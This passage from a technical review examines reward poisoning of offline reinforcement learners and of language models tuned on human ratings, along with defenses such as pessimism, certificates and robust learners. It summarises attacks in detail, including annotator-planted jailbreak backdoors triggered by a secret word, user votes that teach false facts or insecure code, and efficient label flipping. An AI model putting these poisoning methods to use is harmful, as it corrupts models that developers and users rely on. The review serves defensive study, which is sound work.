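The theorem needs the potential of the starting state to be 0. Otherwise, shaping adds a constant that is the same for all policies but differs between rewards, so it can change which reward is worst for a policy. Suppose two actions have rewards that can each be anything from 0 to 1. Every policy then has a worst case of 0. Subtracting the second action's reward from both sets the second to 0 and lets the first be anything from −1 to 1. A policy that takes the first action with probability p now has a worst case of −p, so the second action wrongly looks safer. In their larger experiments, Liu and colleagues enforce the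 condition only approximately, with a small penalty during training.

The first experiment used a grid world in which the adversary could be observed directly. In theory, the adversary gains nothing from moving in potential-based directions, since these do not lower the return, but noise in its estimates consistently pushed part of each update in those directions. Removing them substantially raised the worst-case return that training reached.

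Liu and colleagues then trained policies on eight simulated tasks, including walking robots, two Atari games and a robot hand turning a pen. They used two standard definitions of U. Average scores on the original rewards rose by 17.6% with the first and 39.0% with the second. Much of the second figure comes from one running robot whose score doubled. The plain mean of the eight percentage gains is about 34%.

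In a further test, the researchers raised the low rewards of a two-legged robot learning to walk, so that moving backward could be rewarded. On the original reward, the standard method then scored −260, and the new method, which removes the potential-based part of the reward, scored −188. When the researchers put that part back in four equal steps, the score fell at every step, from −188 to −260. So a term that cannot change the best policy still made this learner worse, as it can for any learner that falls short of the exact optimum. But the new method had scored 3,386 without the altered rewards. Removing the potential-based term left nearly all of the damage in place, because the change that made walking backward attractive was not potential-based.

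The method also needs good samples, because it estimates the harmless part by trying several actions in each state. With only four samples, it did worse than the standard method on one robot. These learners all trained online and could collect more data, which an offline learner cannot do.

### A single rated answer

Much user feedback concerns one reply at a time. The prompt x is the state, the reply y is the action, and the episode ends when the user rates it. With a potential of 0 at the end, the only potential-based term is

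F(x, y) = γΦ(end) − Φ(x) = −Φ(x)

The reply y does not appear on the right-hand side, so shaping can add the same constant to the reward for every reply to a prompt. Any change that favors one of those replies over another is non-invariant. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a learner with a single state. If it has n actions, potential-based shaping accounts for one dimension of the possible reward changes, and the other n − 1 affect how the actions compare. For 1,000 prompts with four possible replies each, a designer can choose 1,000 constants freely, and the remaining 3,000 dimensions affect how replies to the same prompt compare.

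Some honest corrections pass this test. One is subtracting each user's average from that user's ratings, which adjusts for one user approving of nine replies in ten and another of three in ten. This is potential-based as long as the learner knows which user it is serving. Kuaishou's correction for video length fails because length is a property of the recommended video, which is the action. Adding thumbs ratings to a chatbot's reward also fails. In the earlier comparison of a candid and a flattering reply, sincere ratings with weight w shifted the result by 0.4w. A competitor with enough false accounts could produce the same average ratings, and each reply would then have the same F as it does with sincere ratings.

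### What a comparison requires

The route comparison works only if the log contains more than one route. If the log has no row for "ask first", the owner can add up F only for answering, so the comparison would flag neither the potential of 0.7 that led the offline learner to the unlogged action nor a bonus of 0.4 for answering.

This problem is most severe in logs of single replies, because most prompts appear once, with one reply. Suppose an attacker adds 0.4 to the reward of every flattering reply. On each row, the change equals −Φ(x) for some choice of Φ, so the log is consistent with a harmless explanation. A table with a separate entry for each prompt would learn nothing from the change, but a language model generalizes across prompts and would learn that flattery is rewarded. To detect the attack, the owner would need several rated replies to the same prompt, or would have to group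 similar prompts and assume that one potential fits the whole group.

All these methods also need a clean reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training several reward models with different techniques or data and looking for clusters among them, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. But if all the models learn from the same poisoned log, they may agree because they have all learned the attacker's reward.

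## Whether cautious offline learners withstand hostile rewards

An owner who has no clean rewards for comparison has to rely on the learner to withstand false ones. Most offline learners are pessimistic about actions with few records, a caution that researchers introduced to deal with gaps in the data rather than attacks. It might still protect against false rewards, because a learner that stays close to the logged behavior can do little harm if that behavior was good.

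Pessimism takes several forms. Some learners subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. Others lower the estimated values of unlogged actions, as CQL does, or penalize a policy for departing from the one that produced the log. In each case, an action with no records looks bad. So does an action that leads to a situation with no records, because the low value of the later step carries back to the earlier one. The learner therefore prefers courses of action that the log covers from start to finish.

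### Counting the false ratings

Suppose the log contains 100 chats in which the assistant answered a vague question immediately, and users approved 60 of those answers. In 20 other chats it asked a clarifying question first, and users approved all 20 answers. The average ratings are 0.6 for answering immediately and 1 for asking first, so without pessimism the returns are still 0.6 and 0.9.

A cautious learner subtracts 1/√n from each average rating, where n is the number of records behind it. Answering immediately is then worth 0.6 − 1/√100 = 0.5, and asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − 1/√20), or about 0.70. The learner still asks, but the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2. This assumes the learner knows that the question itself always earns 0. If it also subtracted 1/√20 for that step, asking would be worth only 0.475, and the learner would answer immediately even without an attack.

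The table shows how many false ratings an attacker has to add to change the decision.

| What the attacker adds | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disapprovals of the answer after asking | 11 | 7 |
| The same, if that answer had 100 approved records | 51 | 58 |
| Approvals of "answer now" | 301 | 77 |
| Approvals of an action that was never logged | 1 | 12 |

In the first row, k false disapprovals lower the average for the later answer to 20/(20 + k). The value of asking falls below 0.6 after 11 false disapprovals without the penalty, but after only 7 with it. At k = 7, the average is 0.74, the penalty is 0.19 and asking is worth 0.49.

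For the last row, suppose the attacker wants the assistant to respond to vague questions by recommending a product, which it has never done. Without the penalty, one false approval gives this action an average of 1, which is higher than 0.9. With the penalty, one false approval is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and the attacker needs 12 to exceed 0.70.

Pessimism therefore makes it harder to promote a new action and easier to discredit a good action that has few records. When the good action has 100 records, the penalty helps slightly. An attacker who wants the learner to answer immediately would discredit the 20 good chats with or without the penalty, since that takes far fewer false ratings than praising the immediate answers.

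### Good behavior from false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that caution can protect a learner. They took standard logs of simulated robots and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five existing offline learners on these logs and scored them on the original task. The table gives the results for ATAC, one of the more strictly pessimistic learners, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one.

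| Log | Copying the log | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping robot, many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, expert policy | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Running robot, mediocre and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, all three sets of false rewards produced a better policy than the true rewards did. When every reward was zero, the hopping robot stayed upright for an average of almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 under the true rewards and 457 in the log.

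Li and colleagues explain this with a "survival instinct". A recording stops when the robot falls, so a state just before a fall has nothing after it in the log. A pessimistic learner avoids such states, whatever the rewards, and heads for states from which the log continues. In the mediocre policy's log, the robot got furthest in the longest recordings, so staying within the log for as long as possible meant hopping well. Simple copying does not have this effect because it also reproduces the steps that led to falls.

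Li and colleagues also proved a general version. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were maximizing the recorded reward while staying within the logged data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the learned policy is good for any recorded reward, even one chosen by an attacker. They call such a log positively biased. Data from an optimal policy meet this condition because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data.

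The condition fails in the second and fourth rows. The log with many policies contains many ways to stay upright, some of them poor, so the learner needs the rewards to choose among them. The running robot's recordings all have the same length, so surviving gives the learner no information about how fast to run. With the mixed log, the learner did worse on false rewards than simple copying did. More varied data usually help an offline learner, but here they also gave false rewards more influence.

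Some of the protection came from how the researchers prepared the experiments. For the hopping robot and a two-legged walker, they deleted the records of falls whenever they used false rewards. Otherwise the learner could have fallen without departing from the logged behavior. With negated rewards, it would also have had an incentive to fall, because falling ends the penalties. In a second set of tests, with robot arms, they marked each success as the end of a recording and let failures run into a time limit. They note that without this mark, all the recordings would have had the same length and generally no useful bias.

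They also tuned four of the five learners, including ATAC, separately for each log and each kind of false reward. They tried up to four settings and kept the one that performed best on the real task. An owner with a poisoned log and no clean rewards could not do this. The results show that the learners could produce good policies, but an owner might not have found the right settings.

Chat logs may not have a helpful bias. A long conversation can mean that the user was interested or that the assistant kept misunderstanding, so a learner that prefers long recordings might just prolong chats. A system trained on single replies has no later steps, so caution protects it only if nearly all the logged replies were good. In the example, the log contains both immediate answers and clarifying questions. Either choice keeps the learner within the log, so it chooses between them based on the ratings.

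The same stability makes it harder to correct what a learner picks up from bad data. Li and colleagues warn that a learner can pick up racial or gender bias from logged behavior, and that relabeling the data with different rewards may not remove the bias.

### An attack designed for cautious learners

Anyone who checked the log would notice that every reward had been negated. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes a more selective attack. The attacker can see the whole log but change only the rewards, and does not know which algorithm the victim will use. The attacker assumes only that the victim will find nearly the best policy among those the log covers. This assumption is reasonable for a pessimistic learner, so the victim's caution makes its behavior easier to predict.

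In Xu and colleagues' policy contrast attack, the attacker first works out which of the covered policies are good and which are bad, then changes rewards so that a bad one looks better than the good ones. The attacker does not have to make the victim try anything new. Xu and colleagues capped the total change at the amount needed to flip the signs of a random 30% of the rewards, and the change to any one reward at twice the largest reward in the log.

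The researchers tested the attack on six combinations of log and learner. The learners were CQL, TD3+BC and IQL. TD3+BC adds a penalty for departing from the logged actions, and IQL avoids estimating the values of unlogged actions. The "training history" logs contain data from a policy at different stages of its training. The table also gives the lower of the scores from two attacks that the researchers adapted from online learning.

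| Log and learner | Clean | Random flips | Policy contrast | Adapted attacks | All negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, mediocre and expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopping robot, mediocre and expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 16.9 |
| Walking robot, mediocre, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 67.7 |
| Running robot, training history, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
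| Walking robot, training history, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopping robot, training history, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The average score fell from 81 to 55 under the policy contrast attack and to 69 under random flips. In the first three rows, no attack within the budget cut the score by more than about a fifth, but on each training-history log at least one attack cut it by more than half. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that varied logs protect a learner less. However, Xu and colleagues used only one learner per log, so the learners may account for some of the difference.

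The policy contrast attack did less damage than an adapted attack in two of the six cases. The budget was also large, equivalent to changing nearly a third of the ratings in a log of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers reduced the budget to the equivalent of 20% random flips, the attack still worked but did less damage. In a separate test, four learners trained on the same poisoned log of the hopping robot all did worse, although AWAC held up much better than the others.

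The example shows why random flips usually have little effect. If 30% of all ratings flip, the average for immediate answers falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and the average for the later answer falls from 1 to 0.7. Asking is then worth 0.63, which is still more than 0.54, so the learner still asks. Random flips reverse the decision only when they affect more than 43% of the ratings. A defense that withstands random flips may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who chooses which ratings to change.

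The results for CQL on the walking robot seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues report 67.7 with all rewards negated, while Li and colleagues report 14.5. The difference is probably mostly because Li and colleagues deleted the falls. When they did this but kept the true rewards, CQL scored only 2.1, so its failure in their test is weak evidence of how it handles false rewards. The deletion hardly affected ATAC.

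### Where a limited budget does most damage

Qiu and colleagues compared random noise with deliberately chosen changes and studied how an attacker should divide a limited amount of change among the records. They started from the error in each Q-learning update, which is the difference between the target and the current estimate. Records with larger errors have more influence on training. When the sum of the squared changes is capped, the attacker does the most estimated damage by making each change proportional to that record's error.

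Suppose two records have errors of 3 and 1, and the squared changes to their rewards can add up to at most 1. Changing both rewards by 0.71 gives a weighted total of 3 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83. Changing them by 0.95 and 0.32 gives about 3.16, which is 12% more under the same limit.

On logs of the walking robot, Qiu and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that also picked records with large errors but applied the same limit to each. Their method did more damage in 27 of 28 comparisons. In the most damaging setting, BCQ's return fell from 2,984 to 522, compared with 652 under the earlier method. IQL lost only about a third of its return.

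These results are weaker evidence about rewards than they appear, because the formulas change the recorded states (what the robot observed) and do not specify which other parts of a record the attacker alters. Qiu and colleagues did not test changes to rewards alone. In a chat log, changing the state would mean rewriting the conversation, which a user who only leaves a rating cannot do. Qiu and colleagues also state that the attack evades detection, but they report no detection tests.

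### Working backward from the poisoned rewards

Other researchers have designed learners on the assumption that the rewards have been attacked. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) protects against the nearest-reward attack, which makes the smallest change to the rewards that leaves the target policy best by a chosen margin. The defense works out every original reward function that this attack could have turned into the poisoned one, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across them.

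In the example, the rewards are 0.742 for answering immediately, −0.142 for asking and 0.872 for the later answer, so answering immediately has a return 0.1 higher than asking first. If the nearest-reward attack produced these rewards, it raised the reward for answering immediately by some unknown amount, lowered the reward for asking by the same amount, and lowered the reward for the later answer by 0.9 times that amount.

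The best defense is to ask in about 36% of chats and answer immediately in the rest. This policy has a return of 0.707 on both the poisoned and the original rewards, however large the change was. The assistant would get 0.6 without the defense and 0.9 with access to the original rewards. In general, the defense guarantees that the policy does at least as well on the original rewards as on the poisoned ones.

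The guarantee depends on the attacker using this particular attack. Suppose the competitor instead adds 0.4 to "answer now", making the rewards 1, 0 and 1. Answering immediately again leads by 0.1, and with the defense the assistant again asks in 36% of chats. The guaranteed return is now at least 0.964, but the assistant gets 0.707. That is still better than 0.6, though the owner would have relied on a false guarantee.

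The owner also has to set an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the real margin exceeds that limit, the defense treats the poisoned rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy. A generous limit can reduce return unnecessarily when nobody has attacked; in the example, the loss would be 0.036.

The paper reports tests of the defense in two small environments, with 9 and 18 states. The defense clearly improved on the target policy whenever the assumed margin was at least as large as the real one. It needs a separate entry for every state and action and a known model of how the environment responds. The paper leaves extending it to larger learners for future work.

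### A limit that more data cannot remove

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker replace a fixed share of the records with anything. They proved that some loss is then unavoidable for every learner, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

The proof uses the action with the fewest records. Suppose a log has 20 ratings for each of 50 actions, and an attacker can change 1% of the 1,000 ratings. The attacker uses all 10 changes on one action and raises its average from 0.5 to 1, above another action's honest average of 0.75.

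The learner sees averages of 1 and 0.75 and cannot tell whether an attack took place. If it chooses the action with the higher average and there was an attack, it loses 0.25, because that action is really worth 0.5. It also loses 0.25 if it chooses the other action and there was no attack, because the action it gave up is really worth 1. A log ten times as large does not help, because 1% of it also contains ten times as many ratings.

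The unavoidable loss grows in proportion to the share of altered records, the number of steps and the number of features the learner uses to describe situations and actions. In a plain table, each state-action pair counts as a feature. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once the number of features reaches 1 divided by the altered share, which is 100 features if the attacker changes 1% of the records.

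They also built a learner that comes close to this limit by replacing ordinary regression with a version that resists false records. If the log covers every kind of action well, the learner needs no pessimism. If coverage is incomplete, it needs a penalty that accounts for both corruption and missing data. To set that penalty, the owner has to know what share of the records was altered, which an owner who suspects an attack will seldom know. The researchers also proved that, in general, no offline learner can adapt to an unknown share.

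In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to more kinds of learners by giving uncertain records less weight. They measured the total amount of corruption instead of the share of altered records. For linear learners, the extra loss grows with this total and shrinks as the number of episodes rises, so doubling the data halves the extra loss if the total stays the same, but not if the attacker keeps corrupting the same share of records. The log has to cover what the best policy would do, and the owner again has to know the amount of corruption.

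Later work applies these ideas to other kinds of data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) covers people's preferences between alternatives, and *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) covers problems in which only a few of many features matter.

### Certificates for a trained policy

Bounds of this kind describe how the loss grows, but they rarely give an owner a usable number. A certificate does, by guaranteeing that the policy's action or return stays within a stated limit if an attacker altered no more than a stated amount of the data.

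*COPA*, published in 2022, obtains certificates by voting. It divides the logged episodes into separate parts, trains one policy on each part, and takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing one episode affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for asking. Each changed vote can cut the 20-vote lead by two, so the decision is safe against 9 additions or removals. Editing an episode counts as removing one and adding another, so the assistant would still ask if an attacker had edited any 4 conversations, however drastically.

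A second kind of certificate gives a lower limit on the return. COPA computes it by following every sequence of events that a given number of changes could cause. This works only if the environment always responds to an action in the same way, and users do not respond that consistently. The tests used two Atari games and a driving simulation, and the number of changes that the policies could tolerate differed considerably across these three environments.

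Splitting the data for voting also leaves each policy with less evidence. If COPA divides the 120 chats in the example into 50 parts, the 20 chats in which the assistant asked can reach at most 20 parts, so at least 30 policies have no record of asking. If these policies are pessimistic, they will vote to answer immediately, and asking will lose even without an attack, although it is the better action. The certificate would then guarantee the worse action, because it covers only whether the decision is stable. Using fewer parts would give each policy more data, but an attacker would then need to change fewer votes.

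Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced voting among separate parts with differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any record can influence a result. They add a measured amount of random noise during training and train several policies in this way. The certificates also cover environments that respond unpredictably and actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For the return, the guarantee has the form

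J(poisoned) ≥ e⁻ᵏ · (J(clean) − bδ)

Here J is the expected return on the original task, b is the largest possible return, and k and δ measure how much the altered records could have influenced training. If δ is negligible, a k of 0.69 guarantees at least half of the expected return from training on the clean log. Adding more noise lowers k but usually makes the policy worse, even when the log is clean.

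Liu and colleagues report that their method limits the loss to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. An attacker with many false accounts could realistically poison 7%. But in the example, a learner with a clean return of 0.9 would have a guaranteed return of 0.45. The competitor's attack lowers the return to 0.6, so it would succeed completely without breaking the guarantee. To rule it out, the owner would need a certificate for the action itself, showing that the assistant would still ask when it received a vague question.

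## Whether many honest users drown out a few hostile ones

Large platforms collect ratings from so many people that a small hostile group may have little influence. If so, the platform needs neither a special learner nor a clean copy of the rewards. Tests on language models trained from ratings suggest that the group's influence depends largely on whether honest users have rated the kind of reply the group wants to change.

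### How a language model learns from votes

Preference tuning trains a language model directly on which replies people approved of or preferred. The data are either votes on single replies, such as a thumbs-up, or choices between two replies to the same prompt. For choices, the usual assumption is that raters pick reply y over reply z with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

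Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. If 70% of raters prefer y, the estimated difference in reward is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these choices. They then train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and uses this quantity as the reward:

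r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. Training raises this reward for chosen replies relative to rejected ones. A related method, KTO, works with single votes and makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

DPO and KTO are offline learning when the ratings are a fixed log, because nobody reacts to what the model writes during training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) call this kind of training "offline RLHF" in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. When training uses a separate reward model, as in Meta's work on hearts, only the evidence about people's preferences comes from the log.

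### The case for dilution

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer a response that asks for clarification of a vague question over one that answers immediately. If 1% of all raters are hostile and always choose the immediate answer, support for asking falls to 69.3% and the difference in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.81. Hostile raters would have to make up about 29% of the total to reverse the preference.

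Honest raters also disagree, so training already has to handle contradictory labels. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) suggest this as one reason RLHF was "surprisingly robust" to their attack. Their attacker is a hired annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as better, aiming to produce a chat model that behaves safely until someone uses the word. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy column shows how often the reward model scored the safer reply higher when the prompt contained the word.

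| Share of labels poisoned | Reward model's accuracy | Did the chat model learn the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 38.2% | Only with a second round of training, or for a single topic |
| 4% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Corrupting even 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from the later stage of training, where the chat model writes its own replies. The annotator cannot label these replies, so the model has to produce harmful ones before the corrupted reward model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both stages used the same prompts. Both assumptions help the attacker, who might need to corrupt more than 5% of the labels if the developer were more careful.

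An attacker who can also write the replies needs to corrupt a smaller share of the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons in which the better reply praised or criticized a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and about 5% of another. In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 replies to every prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. The attack counted as successful if the intended opinion became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of replies. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the 12 cases where the attacker wanted praise, praise appeared in at least 95% of replies. Training amplified the false preferences because each round gave the reward model more of the intended replies to choose from.

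The attack depended on corrupting both the replies that the language model first imitated and the reward model's training data. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned language model's replies, the selected reply rarely contained the attacker's opinion unless most of the replies did. Developers can therefore weaken the attack by taking the two datasets from different sources.

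### Learning a preference without acting on it

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured separately whether models learned poisoned preferences and whether they acted on them. They trained two models with DPO on comparisons, 10% of which were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the prompt was about AI and the chosen reply expressed an unsolicited negative opinion of AI. The rejected reply gave similar information without the opinion.

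| Model | Poisoned pairs in which the model favored the attacker's reply | Negative replies to new prompts about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% before, 98.7% after | 1% before, 30% after |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% before, 99.6% after | 1% before, 7% after |

This is evidence that DPO limits an attack, but not that honest data cancel it out. The models learned almost every poisoned preference even though nine-tenths of the pairs were clean. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO limits the attack because it trains the model on the relative probability of two replies. A model that gives the attacker's reply a probability of 0.2% and the rejected reply 0.1% ranks the attacker's reply higher, but will nearly always write something else.

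In their main experiments, models instead learned to imitate written answers, and attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of new prompts with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. Those experiments used different models and mostly different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% could be partly due to chance.

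### What an ordinary user can do

These attackers supply training data or work as annotators. An ordinary user can write prompts and vote on the replies, but cannot edit the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether prompts and votes are enough to teach a model something false.

In the attack, the user writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true reply and a false one, then approves the false reply when it appears and disapproves of the true one. The false reply has to appear some of the time for the user to approve it, but if it always appeared, approval would change little. The prompt also has to resemble questions that other people will ask later, so that the training affects the model's answers to those questions.

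The first experiment measured an upper bound on the attack's effect. The attacker had privileged access to the training data and could add false statements with positive labels directly to the log, without having to get the model to produce them. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. These figures show how much preference tuning can change what a model states as fact, but not how much a user without this access can change it.

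The results for an ordinary user are lower and vary more. The results in the table are for the same amount of data and the same share of poisoned examples.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | From 5% to 51%, or 65% with a stronger version of the prompt | The model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | The model kept to its original answers |
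| An insecure way of writing code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would produce the false answer half the time. The 51% result therefore shows that the model no longer favored the true answer, but not that it had adopted the false one. The figure for financial news is stronger evidence, although the model was already unreliable there before the attack.

The attempts to teach facts and news also failed on open-ended questions with larger logs of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. The insecure code was much easier to teach. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew both ways of writing the code and only had to change which one it favored, whereas to learn a new fact it has to override what it already knows. If so,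 users' votes are more dangerous when they promote a bad habit the model already has.

The training method also mattered. The results in the table come from KTO. With DPO, the false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but DPO's effect on multiple choice is several times smaller. This agrees with the weak transfer that Wu and colleagues found.

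Neither attack noticeably affected the model's general ability. On a short test covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack, 62.9% after it, and about 60% after the ordinary user's attack. An owner who checked only such a test would probably not notice either attack.

### How few labels are enough

An annotator who flips labels can have more effect with each flip by choosing carefully which ones to flip. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which raises costs because providers often charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, takes the comparisons in which raters preferred the shorter reply, discards those where a clean reward model gives the two replies very different quality scores, and, of the rest, flips those with the largest difference in length. With 5% of the labels flipped,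 the model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the flips were chosen at random from the comparisons where raters had preferred the shorter reply. The random flips also did more damage to safety, which would make that attack easier to notice.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an attacker needs to flip. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of n features of the reply, so the labels affect the trained reward only through n totals, one for each feature. An attacker who wants a particular reward can use any set of flips that gives the right totals, and can find the smallest such set with a convex program.

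If reply length is the only feature, flipping one comparison where the replies differ by 100 words changes the total as much as flipping ten where they differ by 10 words. Both produce the same trained reward, so the attacker can make one flip instead of ten. Many such substitutions exist when there are many more comparisons than features, but there may be none when features outnumber comparisons. The attacker therefore needs more flips when the reward model has more features.

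Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to RankPoison's choice of 5% of the labels:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20% to 30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |

The models had between 3,072 and 5,120 features, which explains why the attack could not be reduced on the smallest dataset. The reduced attack usually kept much of the original's effect, but on HH-RLHF it made one model's answers only 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original.

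A larger log can therefore help an attacker, because it offers more labels to choose from. But the calculation assumes that the attacker can see the whole log, change any label in it and predict the reward model's features. An annotator who handles a small part of the data can change fewer labels, and an ordinary user cannot change anyone else's votes.

Yang, Xu and Lai derived a lower limit on the number of flips for DPO, using a simplified model that also works with weighted features. They showed that flipping a label always pushes the learner by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the learner has already learned. To make a target policy the result of training, the flips together have to cancel the push that the original data exert against that policy. If the size of this push is g, the attacker needs at least

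g / (2β)

flips. With g = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 50. Even 50 flips are enough only if each has the greatest possible effect and all push in the right direction. A hundred equally strong flips in the same direction push 100 times as hard as one, but if their directions are at right angles to one another, they push only 10 times as hard. Yang and colleagues turned this into a test that can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will reach a given target.

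Their experiments do not show how often an attacker could reach a real target. In one test on real comparisons, they first chose 7 of 50 labels to flip and calculated the target from those flips, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. Their algorithms then found the same 7. Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, though a fast approximate method may be good enough for an attacker.

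### When the share matters and when the number does

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of cases. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number, because two rounds of training on 3% poisoned data had less effect than one round on 5%. But their experiment cannot really separate the two, since the second round repeated the same examples and their dataset had a fixed size, so the share and the number always rose together.

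The results are easier to reconcile if we consider which subjects the honest ratings cover. Suppose a log has 10,000 honest votes, 100 of them about vague questions, and the learner treats each subject separately. Of those 100 votes, 70 are for asking a clarifying question first and 30 are for answering immediately. An attacker then adds false votes for answering immediately.

| Honest log | Honest votes on vague questions | False votes needed | As a share of the honest log |
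|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 votes | 70 to 30 | 41 | 0.41% |
| 20,000 votes, with twice as many on every subject | 140 to 60 | 81 | 0.41% |
| 20,000 votes, with all the new ones on other subjects | 70 to 30 | 41 | 0.21% |
| 20,000 votes, with none on vague questions | None | 1 | 0.005% |

An attacker has to keep up with new honest votes on the choice under attack, so the hostile share of those votes matters, but if the new votes concern other subjects, only the number of hostile votes matters. The lower limit on the number of flips needed to attack DPO behaves the same way. When each new honest rating opposes the attacker's policy, doubling the log doubles both g and this minimum. Ratings on unrelated matters leave g roughly unchanged.

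Hillel and colleagues explain their result similarly. The poisoned examples all push toward the same behavior, while the clean feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and does not cancel them. Hardly any honest rater had mentioned the animal invented for the experiment. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's attacker wanted harmful replies to every kind of request, and honest annotators had consistently marked such replies as worse. When the attacker targeted a single topic, poisoning 3% of the data was enough.

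A real language model falls between these cases, because what it learns about one subject affects others. Honest feedback that favors accuracy in general might protect a subject that nobody has rated, but false votes on one subject might also spread to others. The arithmetic above therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

Some results from training on text suggest that clean data may not dilute an attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, however large the model or its dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean examples even strengthened an attack. The poisoned examples were number sequences that a model instructed to respond only in German wrote for a user called Michael. The clean examples were sequences that an unaltered model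 wrote for other users. A model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned sequences never responded in German, even when it received as much training as a model given the largest mixture, but adding clean examples produced German responses. The contrast between users probably taught the model that the name mattered. Both findings concern text that a model learns to reproduce, so they only hint at what might happen with votes.

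However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a log grows in proportion to the log's size. This matches the table's prediction for a larger log that contains more honest ratings on the same choice.

### From simulated logs to production

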